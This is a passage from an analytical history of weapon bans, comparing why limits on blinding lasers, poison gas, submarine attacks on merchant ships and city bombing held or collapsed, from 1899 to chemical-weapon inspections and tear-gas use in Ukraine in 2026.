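A weapon is easier to cancel before an army has built its plans around it. In 1995, the United States had ordered only 50 LCMS weapons for operational units. If it had already bought all 2,500, trained troops to use them and made them part of its tactics, officers would have had more reason to defend them. No service had yet made blinding part of its way of fighting, which would also favour the ban under Legro's theory.

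Acting early has a disadvantage too, because campaigners have no victims to point to. The Red Cross partly overcame this by comparing lasers with gas. By January 1995, 25 countries had spoken in favour of a protocol, but many ministries still thought the weapons were far off. The news that the LCMS and ZM-87 lasers were nearly ready for sale made the danger harder to dismiss. The ban may have succeeded because it came when the weapon was close enough to worry governments, but before it was established enough for armies to resist a ban.

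Early timing cannot explain why the ban on expanding bullets lasted, since Britain had already manufactured them and used them in two wars. Early bans can also fail. Governments let the 1899 ban on dropping explosives from balloons expire once aircraft looked promising. The ban on blinding lasers also came early, but no later discovery made those weapons look indispensable. In both early bans, what governments came to believe about the weapon's usefulness seems to have mattered more than the date.

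A stronger argument for acting early is that even a narrow or failed rule can help later campaigners. The 1868 ban did not cover expanding bullets, but members of the British Parliament cited it against them in the 1890s. Delegates at The Hague then applied its standard of useless suffering to the Dum Dum bullet, and Sweden and Switzerland applied the same standard to lasers in 1986. Early rules made these later bans easier to propose. It is harder to show that those early rules made armies more likely to comply, and few rules would count as failures if a broken rule were considered a success because a later treaty built on it.

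## Chemical weapons: useless, deterred or forbidden?

Unlike expanding bullets and blinding lasers, gas once looked as if it might decide a war. Armies used it on a huge scale from 1915 to 1918. During the Second World War the great powers built up large stocks but did not use them in battle against each other. The utility view explains this restraint by the generals' disappointment with gas, and the reciprocity view by each side's fear of the other's stocks. Scholars who stress stigma think governments had come to regard gas as shameful. These explanations lead to different expectations about whether a government would use gas against an enemy that had no masks, or no gas of its own.

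### How the ban on gas shells failed

The Hague Declaration of 1899 forbade "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". A shell that also threw out metal fragments had more than one object, and gas released from a container on the ground involved no projectile. The United States refused to join. Its naval delegate, Captain Alfred Mahan, said that nobody had yet made such a shell and that gas might be no crueller than a torpedo that drowned hundreds of sailors.

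In 1915, German forces used both gaps in the declaration. In January they fired about 18,000 tear gas shells at Russian troops near Bolimów in Poland. The shells also contained explosive, so German officials could say that spreading gas was not the shells' only purpose. The attack failed because the liquid hardly evaporated in the cold. On 22 April, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened more than 5,000 cylinders and let the wind carry about 150 tonnes of chlorine into French trenches. German officials argued that the declaration did not apply because nobody had fired a projectile. This defence was weak, since the Hague Regulations of 1907 separately forbade "poison or poisoned weapons".

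The chlorine opened a gap several kilometres wide, but German commanders had treated the attack as a trial and had few reserves to send through it. Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, who commanded a German army in the west, had warned that the enemy would copy the weapon and use it more often, because the wind in Flanders usually blows towards the German side. Others doubted that Allied industry could respond quickly, but British troops released chlorine from cylinders five months later, at Loos on 25 September. In places the wind blew it back over them.

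The failure of the 1899 rule fits the reciprocity view, because five months is a long delay when a government hopes to break the enemy line in one attack. It also fits the utility view, because Germany faced trenches that ordinary shells could not break. By 1916 both France and Germany were firing shells whose main purpose was to spread lethal gas, and the loopholes no longer mattered.

Gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War by the usual estimate, or roughly 1 per cent of the nine to ten million who died. More than half of the gas deaths were Russian, and the Russian figures are little better than guesses. Deaths alone understate the military effect of gas, since a man who spends two months in hospital is also out of the battle. Gas caused more than a quarter of the American casualties who reached hospital, but fewer than 2 per cent of the gas patients died.

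### What masks changed

At Ypres, soldiers had no protection beyond wet cloth. Within two years the main western armies had masks with filters that stopped chlorine and phosgene if put on in time. Germany responded in July 1917 with mustard agent, an oily liquid that burns the skin and can contaminate ground for days. It hospitalized many men and made captured ground unpleasant to hold, but it did not break the stalemate.

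The weaker gases were also useful because they forced men to wear masks at much lower concentrations than lethal gas did. A few shells could therefore make a whole trench garrison slower and clumsier. According to *The Military Value and Political Implications*, a paper from about 1970 on riot agents in war, the two sides used some 6,000 tons of tear gases and 7,000 tons of gases that irritate the lungs.

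Gas remained deadly to troops with poor equipment. In October 1917, at the start of the battle of Caporetto, German troops fired phosgene into a valley near Bovec and killed several hundred Italian soldiers whose masks could not stop it. This helped the attackers break through. Gas was also more effective than explosives for some purposes against people without masks, such as reaching everyone in a cave or cellar.

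### A promise not to use gas first

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 closed the gaps left in 1899. It covers "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and similar liquids and materials, however an army delivers them, as well as bacteriological weapons, but it bans only their use. Several states, including France, Britain and the Soviet Union, joined with reservations that the protocol bound them only towards other parties and would cease to bind them if an enemy broke it. The result was close to a mutual promise not to use gas first.

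The reservations weakened the rule as a statement of principle but may have helped it in practice. A government that reserved the right to retaliate had a reason to keep stocks of chemical weapons, and those stocks gave its enemies a reason to obey. The United States and Japan, two of the most important powers, were not bound during the Second World War because they did not ratify until 1975 and 1970 respectively.

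Law on owning chemical weapons developed much later. In 1973, *CBW and the Law of War*, from the Stockholm arms-control research institute SIPRI, described it as "still at a rudimentary stage". The law consisted mainly of obligations on particular countries, such as West Germany's renunciation of chemical weapons in 1954.

### Why the stocks went unused in the Second World War

The United States alone made well over 100,000 tonnes of chemical agents during the war. Germany made about 12,000 tonnes of tabun, a nerve agent that can kill through the skin and that the Allies did not have. Germany also murdered millions of people, most of them Jews, in gas chambers and gas vans. Revulsion at killing people with gas did not stop the regime from doing it, so any explanation of its restraint in battle must be specific to fighting an enemy.

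Low expected gain does much to explain why Britain and Germany did not use gas against each other in the Second World War. Soldiers carried masks, and Britain had issued about 38 million to civilians by the outbreak of war. German attacks depended on speed, and gas would have contaminated ground that German troops then had to cross. Most German supply columns also used horses, which are hard to protect from gas. In July 1944 Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, asked his military planners for a cold-blooded study of gas attacks on Germany and called moral objections absurd. The planners advised against such attacks, chiefly because gas would not be decisive and Germany would retaliate. Churchill was unconvinced but wrote that he could not prevail against "the parsons and the warriors at the same time".

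But gas looked more useful to an army on the defensive. In June 1940, when Britain expected an invasion, the head of its army proposed using gas on German troops as they landed. Some of his staff objected on moral grounds, but Churchill favoured the idea and the air force prepared to spray mustard on the beaches. Omar Bradley, who commanded the American landings in Normandy in 1944, later wrote that even a little persistent gas on Omaha Beach "could have cost us our footing there". If Bradley was right, Germany gave up a large advantage by not using gas against the landings.

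Fear of retaliation best explains Germany's decision not to use gas. Churchill had publicly promised in 1942 to gas German cities if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union, and by 1944 the Allied air forces could easily have done so. Otto Ambros, a chemist who helped run the German nerve agent programme, later testified that he had told Hitler in 1943 that the Allies could probably make nerve agents too. Germany therefore did not know that it had a monopoly. The Allies also kept gas close to the front. In December 1943 German aircraft sank an American ship carrying mustard bombs in the Italian port of Bari, and the leak killed more than 80 servicemen and an unknown number of civilians.

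Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, gave two different explanations for Germany's decision not to use gas. *The Military Value and Political Implications* cites his view that Germany held back in late 1944 because it saw no clear advantage and because many leaders found gas repugnant, although Hitler himself had raised the idea. At his trial in 1946, Speer said that sensible officers had rejected gas as "utterly insane" because Allied bombers would then have gassed unprotected German cities. As a defendant, Speer had reason to stress other people's good sense, but the vulnerability of those cities is not in doubt. Scharre and Lamberth also hold that once fighting has begun, fear of reprisal restrains armies more than the world's disapproval does.

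Fear of retaliation is a less convincing explanation for Germany's restraint during its victories of 1939 to 1941, when it seemed to be winning without gas and had little reason to introduce it. Unpreparedness also matters most as an explanation in those years. Britain had only a small stock of gas in June 1940. No army had made gas central to its plans, which Legro attributes to military culture. By 1944 factories had filled the depots, so a shortage of gas no longer explains much.

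The evidence for stigma is stronger on the American side. President Roosevelt said in 1943 that the "general opinion of civilized mankind" had outlawed chemical weapons and that the United States would use them only in retaliation. Tear gas is a further test because it causes little lasting harm. Amos Fries, the head of the US Army's Chemical Warfare Service, and his co-author Clarence West had predicted that armies would use almost as much tear gas as more poisonous gas in the next war. According to *The Military Value and Political Implications*, both sides stocked tear gas or vomiting agents in the Second World War, but neither used them. In Korea, American officers occasionally asked to use tear gas and were always refused. This restraint suggests that governments treated all gas as a single category, perhaps because of stigma or because they feared that tear gas would start an exchange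 of something worse.

The utility view has most difficulty explaining why the United States did not use gas against Japan, since gas would have reached soldiers in caves and Marshall proposed using it in May 1945. But this case does not isolate the effect of stigma. Until Germany surrendered that month, an American gas attack in the Pacific might have started gas warfare in Europe, and the war with Japan lasted only about three months after the surrender.

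### Gas against people who could not reply

States that used lethal gas after 1918 usually chose victims with poor protection and little or no gas of their own. Several of them refrained from using it against better-armed enemies.

| User and victims | Victims' protection | Could they reply with gas? | Enemy against whom the same state held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy in Ethiopia, 1935–36 | Almost none | No | Britain and its allies, 1940–43 |
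| Japan in China, 1937–45 | Few masks | Hardly | The United States and Britain, apart from a few small incidents |
| Egypt in Yemen, 1963–67 | Almost none | No | Israel, 1967 |
| Iraq against Iran, 1983–88 | Poor at first, better later | Hardly | The American-led coalition, 1991 |
| Iraq against Kurdish villages and towns, 1987–88 | Almost none | No | The American-led coalition, 1991 |
| Syria against rebel-held areas, 2013–18 | Little | Hardly | No comparable war |

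These attackers had military reasons for using gas. Italian aircraft sprayed mustard on Ethiopian soldiers, many of whom were barefoot, and on the routes they used. At Yichang in 1941, a Japanese garrison close to defeat used gas to stop a Chinese assault. Egyptian aircraft gassed Yemeni villages in mountains where ground troops had trouble fighting. Iraq first used mustard to stop massed Iranian attacks, and by 1988 it was using nerve agents in its own offensives, including the recapture of the Faw peninsula. At Halabja that March, Iraqi aircraft killed several thousand people, most of them Kurdish civilians, in a single day.

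Utility and lack of deterrence both fit the table, because poor countries and rebels tend to lack both masks and chemical factories. Separating the two explanations requires cases where the enemy had only one of these weaknesses. Soviet civilians had little protection in 1942, but their government and its allies could retaliate, and Germany did not gas Soviet cities, which supports deterrence. Iranian troops received better masks and antidotes as the war with Iraq went on but could still hardly retaliate with gas, and Iraq used more of it. This also supports deterrence, and suggests that gas keeps some value even against partly protected troops.

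Neither military uselessness nor deterrence explains every war in which a state could have gassed helpless enemies and did not. The United States held lethal gas during the Vietnam War and was fighting guerrillas whose home-made gauze masks gave them almost no protection. Tear gas had proved useful for clearing tunnels that explosives could not reach. A lethal agent would have reached them too, so Martin's view that lethal gas had no military use there is doubtful. The United States may have been deterred by the possibility that the Soviet Union or China would supply North Vietnam with gas in response, but stigma and the expected outcry abroad seem at least as likely to explain its restraint.

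### The ban on possession and the case of Syria

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, in force since 1997, forbids states to make, hold or transfer chemical weapons, or to use them in any circumstances. It allows no reservations to its articles, so a member may not keep gas for retaliation. The United States had accepted this condition in May 1991, when President George H. W. Bush promised to give up even retaliation once a convention was in force. American forces had just defeated Iraq without gas, which suggests that at least one great power could by then easily do without it.

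The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit chemical plants and check that members destroy the weapons they declare. The United States destroyed the last declared stocks in July 2023, bringing the total destroyed worldwide to more than 72,000 tonnes. Roper, in *Statement to the 104th Session of the Executive Council*, welcomed this on Britain's behalf as "the destruction of all declared chemical weapon stockpiles".

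Destroying a country's declared stockpile does not necessarily eliminate its chemical weapons, as Syria shows. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta killed at least hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but concealed part of its programme. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reported that inspectors had resolved only 7 of 26 outstanding issues about Syria's declarations, and that more than 100 sites may have been involved in the programme. The new government cooperates with inspectors but could not always keep track of the remains. When inspectors went to a base near Aleppo in January 2026 to examine 75 cylinders, the cylinders were gone, and Syrian officials told them that a local scrapyard had reportedly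 destroyed them. In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

Syrian forces also kept using gas after Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. They turned mainly to chlorine, which members may legally make and own because industry needs it, and used sarin again at Khan Shaykhun in 2017. The OPCW statement describes an attack from this period, at Kafr Zeita in October 2016. Investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that an air force helicopter had dropped at least one pressurised cylinder on a cave system, injuring 35 people and affecting dozens more. Gas was militarily useful there because caves protect people against most bombs, and the people inside could not retaliate.

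The possession ban made large supplies of sarin harder to keep, but it also stopped states from threatening to retaliate with chemical weapons, the threat that Schelling thought had made the 1925 agreement work. Other governments now have to punish violations instead. The United States bombed Syrian targets in 2017 and, with Britain and France, in 2018, but most other violations led only to investigations and sanctions.

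Destroying stockpiles does little to prevent the poisoning of individuals, which takes only small quantities. Rampling's *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* cites a British inquiry that held Russia responsible for a woman's death in 2018 from a Novichok nerve agent, and a finding by five European governments that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny died of the toxin epibatidine. Russia denies responsibility for both deaths. Armies may have little use for such poisons, but a security service can use them to kill in a way that is hard to trace.

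### Tear gas returns in Ukraine

The convention lets police use tear gas but forbids it "as a method of warfare". Laboratories working for the OPCW have repeatedly found CS, a common tear gas, in samples from the Ukrainian front. The OPCW (2024) reported it in a grenade and in soil from a trench, and the OPCW (2025) found it in grenades from dugouts and a resting position. The OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025) describes a small drone that Ukrainian border guards shot at as it approached their dugout near Mariivka on 28 February 2025. Both grenades recovered beside the wreck contained CS or related chemicals, and the drone's frame had traces of CS.

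These reports confirm which chemical was used but not who used it. The OPCW has a standing mandate to identify culprits only in Syria, and elsewhere its members must decide case by case whether to do so. With technical help from the OPCW, Ukraine therefore investigated a September 2024 incident itself and in November 2026 blamed Russian forces. Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026) says this was the first investigation to link CS to the Russian military, partly through a video on a pro-Russian Telegram channel. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*, reports that Russia's envoy called the post a fabrication.

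Ukraine counts more than 14,000 uses of riot agents and other toxic chemicals by Russian forces since 2022, and says that soldiers needed medical care in about 3,000 of them. No one outside Ukraine has confirmed a figure close to that. Russia denies using banned munitions and accuses Ukraine of using them, and the OPCW's director-general told members in March 2026 that allegations against both sides were growing. The United States has also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, but the three OPCW reports identify only CS, a riot agent. Dutch and German intelligence concluded in July 2025 that Russia was escalating its chemical attacks, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 110th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*.

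Soldiers are hard to hit while they are in a trench. Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026), a Reuters report, cites Western intelligence findings that Russian troops use the gas to drive Ukrainians into the open and then fire on them. American troops had used the same method. In a May 1967 attack described in *The Military Value and Political Implications*, an American division combined CS with air strikes and a tank assault and killed 74 enemy soldiers. A captured lieutenant said the gas had made his men leave their positions. Small drones now make it easier to drop a grenade into a particular trench, so the weapon has probably become more useful, although the rule has not changed.

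This is when a ban should fail, according to the utility view. Reciprocity seems to have done little to prevent the attacks, perhaps because neither army would suffer much more if both used tear gas. Stigma is also at its weakest here, since police forces use the same chemical on their own citizens. But Russia denies the attacks instead of defending them, and 34 countries and the European Union publicly told it to stop, which shows that some stigma remains.

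### Does a ban make a weapon look useless?

A ban gives armies less reason to improve the forbidden weapon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tonne of high explosive disables ten enemy soldiers and a tonne of existing gas shells disables eight, but that ten years of development would produce gas shells that disable twelve per tonne. An army free to use gas might pay for that development, but one that expected the ban to hold would not, and its officers would then report truthfully that gas is worse than explosive. A historian who used those reports to explain why the ban lasted would be explaining the ban by one of its own effects.

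Defensive measures further reduce the military usefulness of chemical weapons. The 1925 Geneva Protocol and the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention both allow masks, antidotes and training, so protection can keep improving while the weapons stay the same.

American use of CS in Vietnam shows the process in reverse. Once commanders could use it freely, they found new tasks for it and asked for better ways to deliver it. The United States bought 253,000 pounds of CS for the region in 1965 and more than six million pounds four years later. By then it also had grenade-launcher rounds, rockets and drums to drop from helicopters. Officers judging CS in 1964, when they had little more than police hand grenades, would have badly underestimated its usefulness.

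Still, the argument explains only part of gas's poor reputation. From 1915 to 1918, several industrial powers developed gas as fast as they could, with no effective ban to slow them, and it proved a useful supporting weapon but did not decide the war. The 1925 Protocol did not end investment, because it left states free to own gas. Germany later developed nerve agents, and the United States and the Soviet Union spent decades improving them and stockpiled tens of thousands of tonnes. Their armies still treated gas mainly as a way to deter or retaliate against an enemy's use of gas.

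The 1993 Convention is more likely to have the effect that the circularity argument describes, because it stops members from developing and testing chemical weapons as well as using them. Officers who have never trained with gas are now poor judges of what it could do. Chlorine and CS are the chemicals most often confirmed on battlefields since 2014. Industry and the police may lawfully buy them, so an army can obtain them without a secret programme.

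## Submarines and the bombing of cities: too useful, or rules that could not be followed?

The main European enemies in the Second World War did not use gas against each other on the battlefield, but within about a year they were sinking merchant ships without warning and bombing each other's cities. The rules they broke allowed navies to use submarines and air forces to use bombers, as long as they spared certain people.

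Submarines and bombers may have been too useful for limits on their use to hold, or crews may have been unable to obey the limits without great danger. If the danger was the reason, we would expect crews to have followed the rules wherever they safely could. If the weapons were too useful, we would expect governments to have dropped the rules when they saw a large gain in doing so, even where crews could have obeyed.

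### Why a submarine could not behave like a cruiser

When Russia's proposal to ban submarines failed in 1899, many delegates thought the submarine's short range made it suitable only for defending a coast. No rule mentioned submarines, so they came under the old law on capturing merchant ships.

That law allowed a warship to sink an enemy warship on sight, but required it to stop a merchant ship and inspect its papers and cargo. If the merchant ship was carrying forbidden goods, the captors could put some of their own sailors aboard and take it to port. They could sink it only in certain circumstances and after making sure everyone on board was safe.

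A cruiser had the men and the space to do this, but a submarine had a crew of about thirty and no room for prisoners. It also had to surface to stop a ship, and a single hit from a small gun could then leave it unable to dive.

German submarines nevertheless followed the rules at first. In October 1914, one stopped the British steamer *Glitra* off Norway, let the crew get into the lifeboats, and sank the ship by opening its valves. British countermeasures soon made following the rules more dangerous. Britain had begun arming merchant ships in 1913, and Winston Churchill, then navy minister, told Parliament that the guns were only for defence. But Scharre and Lamberth quote instructions telling merchant captains to fire on a submarine that was obviously pursuing them, even if it had not done anything hostile. Captains also had orders to ram surfaced submarines, and the navy sent out armed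 ships disguised as freighters.

### Germany's decisions from 1915 to 1917

In November 1914, Britain declared the whole North Sea a military area as part of its blockade of Germany. Germany responded in February 1915 by declaring a war zone around the British Isles, where its submarines would sink merchant ships without warning. The United States proposed that both sides use submarines against merchant ships only to stop and search them. Germany largely agreed, but Britain refused.

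On 7 May 1915, a German submarine sank the passenger liner *Lusitania*, killing 1,198 people, 128 of them American. After American protests, Germany ordered its commanders to spare passenger ships, and in May 1916 it promised not to sink any merchant ship without warning unless it resisted or tried to escape. Germany withdrew that promise, effective 1 February 1917.

| Period | German practice | Merchant tonnage sunk by submarines, approximate monthly average |
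|---|---|---|
| February to September 1915 | Sinking without warning in the war zone, with growing exceptions | 110,000 |
| October 1916 to January 1917 | Mostly stopping ships first | 325,000 |
| February to July 1917 | Sinking without warning | 635,000 |

These figures show that submarines could follow the rules and still do great damage. In late 1916, when they mostly gave warning, they sank about three times as much shipping per month as in 1915, when they often did not. The increase was largely because Germany had built many more submarines. Lothar von Arnauld de la Perière, the most successful submarine captain of either world war, sank 194 ships and stopped most of them first. He worked mainly in the Mediterranean, where British patrols were weaker, so following the rules was less dangerous there than around the British Isles.

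Germany dropped the rules because its naval leaders thought doing so would win the war. In December 1916, Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff, the chief of the naval staff, calculated that sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month and frightening neutral ships away would force Britain to make peace within five months. He expected the United States to enter the war but thought it would do so too late to matter. Submarines were already sinking more than half that tonnage, so the expected benefit of breaking the rules was that they would sink more ships and keep neutral ships in port.

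Submarines sank the tonnage Holtzendorff had predicted, averaging more than 600,000 tons a month for six months, but contrary to his forecast, Britain kept fighting. It rationed shipping space and from May 1917 increasingly sent merchant ships in escorted convoys, which were much harder for submarines to attack. The United States had declared war in April. German submarines had sunk over 5,000 ships by the end of the war, according to *The Silent Service* (2025), an article from the Lieber Institute, a law institute at the US military academy.

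### The rules of 1930 and 1936

Britain proposed a complete ban on submarines at the Washington conference of 1921–22, but France and others argued that the problem was how navies used them. The conference instead adopted a treaty with rules drafted by Elihu Root, an American delegate. Under these rules, a submarine that could not search a merchant ship and see to the safety of its crew had to let the ship go. The American delegation had received about 400,000 letters and telegrams in favour of restraining submarines and 4,000 in favour of their free use. But France did not ratify the treaty, so it never came into force.

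Britain tried again for a ban in London in 1930, this time with American support. Japan led the opposition, and the conference adopted Root's approach instead. The new rule required any warship, including a submarine, to put a merchant ship's passengers, crew and papers "in a place of safety" before sinking it, unless the merchant ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if land or another vessel was near and the weather was good enough. Root's rules would also have made violators liable to criminal trial, but the 1930 treaty left this out, as a defence lawyer pointed out in a 1946 speech archived by the Harvard Law School Nuremberg Trials Project.

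A protocol of 1936 repeated the rule without an end date. It eventually bound 48 countries, including Germany, according to Hoffman's *Legal Aspects of Submarine Warfare*. Watts reports that the military lawyer W. Hays Parks saw these rules as a substitute for the ban Britain had failed to get. If navies had obeyed them, submarines would have been of little use against trade. Governments that had refused to give up the submarine accepted a rule that took away much of its value, perhaps because signing had no drawback for them in peacetime.

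### The collapse from 1939

German submarine commanders began the Second World War under orders to follow the 1936 rules. Hitler hoped to make peace with Britain and keep the United States out of the war, and he gave up little by showing restraint, because Germany had only 26 ocean-going submarines and could keep about a third of them on patrol at a time. But on 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, a German submarine torpedoed the British liner *Athenia* against orders, killing 112 people. The captain said he had mistaken the liner for an armed cruiser.

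Britain believed the sinking was deliberate. It armed its merchant ships again and had them report submarines by radio, which could bring warships or aircraft. A submarine that surfaced to warn even an unarmed ship therefore risked having its position reported. Within weeks, Germany allowed attacks without warning on ships that used their radios when stopped, and on ships sailing without lights near Britain. By October, its submarines were attacking British shipping largely without restriction.

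The danger to submarines was real, but some German officers were also looking for ways around the rules. Legro cites a naval staff paper of 22 September that proposed silent approval for attacks on darkened ships, provided that commanders wrote in their logs that they had mistaken the ships for warships. He attributes this eagerness to get around the rules to the submarine service's culture.

British submarines at first behaved differently. In December 1939 the *Salmon* found the German liner *Bremen* within easy torpedo range. The submarine's captain surfaced and ordered the liner to stop, as the rules required, but a German aircraft forced him to dive. He could lawfully have sunk the *Bremen* because it was carrying troops. Britain had less reason to break the rules, since its surface ships had already driven most German merchant ships from the sea. With few of those ships left to attack,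 Britain could not do comparable harm to Germany in return, which weakened reciprocity.

The American order of December 1941 to wage unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan is the clearest evidence that the rules failed more because submarines were useful than because the rules could not be followed. The navy gave the order within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, before any Japanese freighter could ram an American submarine or report its position. Some American captains might later have found the rules too dangerous to follow, but the navy dropped them without trying them. Its submarines were as useful as planners had hoped, sinking more than half of the merchant tonnage Japan lost and leaving the country short of oil, food and raw materials.

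### The judgment on Dönitz

After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal tried Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines and later its whole navy. His lawyers argued that enemy aircraft had made it impossible to rescue crews. In the judgment, reproduced by the French history website PHDN, the judges accepted that this might be true but answered that "the Protocol is explicit" and that a commander who could not rescue the crew had to let the ship pass.

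Submarines could always obey the rules by not attacking, but they often could not obey them and still sink many merchant ships. In heavily defended waters, the two explanations, that submarines were too useful to restrict and that the rules could not be followed, therefore overlap. The rules were unworkable only for a navy that was unwilling to give up the sinkings.

Among other charges, the tribunal convicted Dönitz of breaking the protocol by having neutral ships sunk without warning in declared zones, but it did not hold him guilty for attacks on armed British merchant ships. It disregarded his breaches of submarine law when it set his ten-year sentence. The judges cited a British order of May 1940 to sink all ships at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway, and a statement by the American admiral Chester Nimitz that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine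 warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war.

### What governments expected bombing to do

After the balloon ban of 1899 expired and most great powers declined to renew it, the main rule on bombing was an article of the 1907 Hague Regulations that banned attacking undefended towns "by whatever means". Its drafters were thinking of armies on the ground, which had no need to shell an undefended town because they could march into it, but aircraft cannot occupy a town. Most large cities also had some troops or guns, so a government could call almost any target defended.

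In the First World War, German airships and aeroplanes made 78 raids on Britain and killed about 1,400 people. The military damage was small, but the raids caused so much fear that some officers expected heavier bombing to win a war. The Italian general Giulio Douhet predicted "a complete breakdown in social order" in which people would force their government to surrender. Hugh Trenchard, the head of Britain's air force, claimed that bombing's effect on morale was twenty times its material effect, a figure for which Scharre and Lamberth found no evidence.

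British planners estimated in 1937 that a German air offensive could kill 600,000 people in sixty days. German bombing killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain during the Second World War. The planners had extrapolated from a few raids on crowded places with poor shelters.

Such expectations gave governments strong reasons both to limit bombing and to build bombers. In 1923, lawyers at The Hague drafted rules that forbade bombing to terrorise civilians and allowed attacks only on military targets. Away from the front, crews could not attack even a military target if doing so meant bombing civilians indiscriminately. Near the front, they could bomb towns if the military concentration there was important enough to justify the danger to civilians. No government ratified the rules.

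The world disarmament conference that opened in 1932 considered abolishing bombing. Britain wanted to keep it for controlling remote parts of its empire, and delegates could not agree on how to stop countries from converting airliners into bombers. Even so, British officials feared bombing enough that they later considered giving up naval blockade, one of their best weapons, in exchange for limits on air attack.

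### How restraint ended in 1940

On 1 September 1939, President Roosevelt asked the governments at war not to bomb civilians or unfortified cities as long as their enemies also refrained. Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany was already bombing Poland, and later argued that Warsaw was a defended city. Poland could do little in return and made only one air attack on German territory.

Germany and Britain were much more careful with each other. Hitler told his forces not to start an air war with Britain, which could retaliate. According to Wrage's *Compliance with Aerial Bombing Norms*, Britain would not even bomb German warships in dry dock for fear of killing civilians nearby. This restraint ended in stages after Germany attacked in the west on 10 May 1940.

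| Date in 1940 | What happened | The other side's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11–12 May | British aircraft bombed Mönchengladbach, possibly without government approval | Germany did not retaliate |
| 14 May | German aircraft bombed Rotterdam, killing about 1,000 people; Allied newspapers reported 30,000 dead | On 15 May, Britain approved attacks on industry and railways in Germany |
| June to August | Britain bombed industrial targets at night, often hitting homes | Germany bombed targets in Britain, with orders to avoid unnecessary civilian deaths |
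| 24 August | Twelve German bombers missed targets east of London and bombed the capital by mistake | The next night, Britain sent about 100 bombers to Berlin |
| 4–7 September | Hitler threatened to "eradicate" British cities, and mass attacks on London began | Britain gradually widened its attacks on German cities |

Scharre and Lamberth say that accident, miscalculation and emotion caused the final escalation. The mistaken raid on London supports their view. The rule made such mistakes likely because bombers could lawfully attack factories and docks in or near cities, and crews flying at night often did not know where they were.

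Deliberate choices, such as Britain's decision of 15 May, were at least as important. Legro also found that Churchill, by then prime minister, had asked in July about bombing Berlin, with 1 September as the planning date. The raid on London killed only four people, and Churchill had reason to suspect it was a mistake. Hitler sent the crews to the infantry as punishment. The accidental raid gave Churchill a justification for an attack he had already considered.

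Churchill also believed that bombing might win the war. With France defeated and no army able to return to Europe, Britain had few other ways to attack Germany. He wrote on 8 July 1940 that only "an absolutely devastating, exterminating attack by very heavy bombers" would bring Hitler down.

### What bombing achieved

Bombing at first achieved very little. A British study in August 1941 found that only one in three of the aircraft that attacked their targets got within five miles of them. Britain had to abandon the offensive, wait years for better equipment, or choose targets large enough to hit. In February 1942, the government ordered its bombers to concentrate on the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers. The bombers' inaccuracy made the limits unworkable, but the belief that bombing cities would break morale made larger targets attractive.

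That belief was wrong. *‘The most humane of all weapons’* (Goddard and Larkin, 2023) puts German deaths from British and American strategic bombing at over 600,000, though some historians estimate closer to 350,000. Bombing exhausted and demoralised many Germans, but they did not rise against the government, and German arms production grew until mid-1944.

Bombing had military value, so Scharre and Lamberth go too far in calling it largely ineffective. It forced Germany to keep fighters and guns at home. From May 1944, attacks on plants that made oil from coal cut their output from 316,000 tons a month to 17,000 by September, which grounded aircraft and stranded tanks. These plants were military targets even under the draft rules of 1923. By then, killing civilians to lower morale added little or no military value, because attacking oil achieved more. But when Britain turned to bombing cities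 in 1942, it had no force that could reliably hit oil plants.

American officers wanted to bomb specific targets in daylight and objected to British attacks on morale. They accepted heavy losses to do so. In one raid on Schweinfurt, German defences shot down or damaged 198 of 291 bombers. But hitting a specific target still took a great many bombs, and those that missed fell on whatever was nearby. One American officer calculated in 1941 that nine hits on a canal lock would take more than 120 bombers and 1,000 bombs.

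In Japan, American bombers burned whole cities. One night's attack on Tokyo in March 1945 killed about 100,000 people. Japan surrendered that August, after two atomic bombs, the Soviet declaration of war and the destruction of its shipping. Historians still disagree about how much the bombing of cities contributed. Even in Japan, the bombing did not produce the popular revolt that Douhet had predicted.

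### Would total bans have lasted?

Scharre and Lamberth suggest that bans on submarines and military aircraft might have succeeded where limits on their use failed. Under a total ban, no submarine can sink a liner by mistake, and governments do not have to argue about which freighters were armed or which cities were defended. Armies had kept gas in depots under central control, whereas submarine captains and bomber crews were already in action and made their own decisions about targets.

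This argument explains why restraint eroded once war had begun, but it does not show that governments could have agreed on a total ban. They discussed banning submarines in 1899, 1921 and 1930 and abolishing bombing in 1932, and each time some of them refused because they wanted the weapon. Only the limits on targets remained after these proposals failed. A total ban on a weapon that governments value may fail during negotiations, before it can be broken in war.

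Germany's experience after 1919 also suggests that a clear ban is not enough. The Treaty of Versailles forbade it to have any submarines or military aircraft. German engineers kept designing submarines through a company in the Netherlands, and German pilots trained secretly in the Soviet Union. In 1935 Germany revealed its new air force, and Britain signed an agreement that allowed Germany to have submarines. The winners of the war had kept these weapons themselves, so a ban that applied to every country might have lasted longer. But countries would still have been tempted to cheat, because one that did would have had a weapon its enemies lacked.

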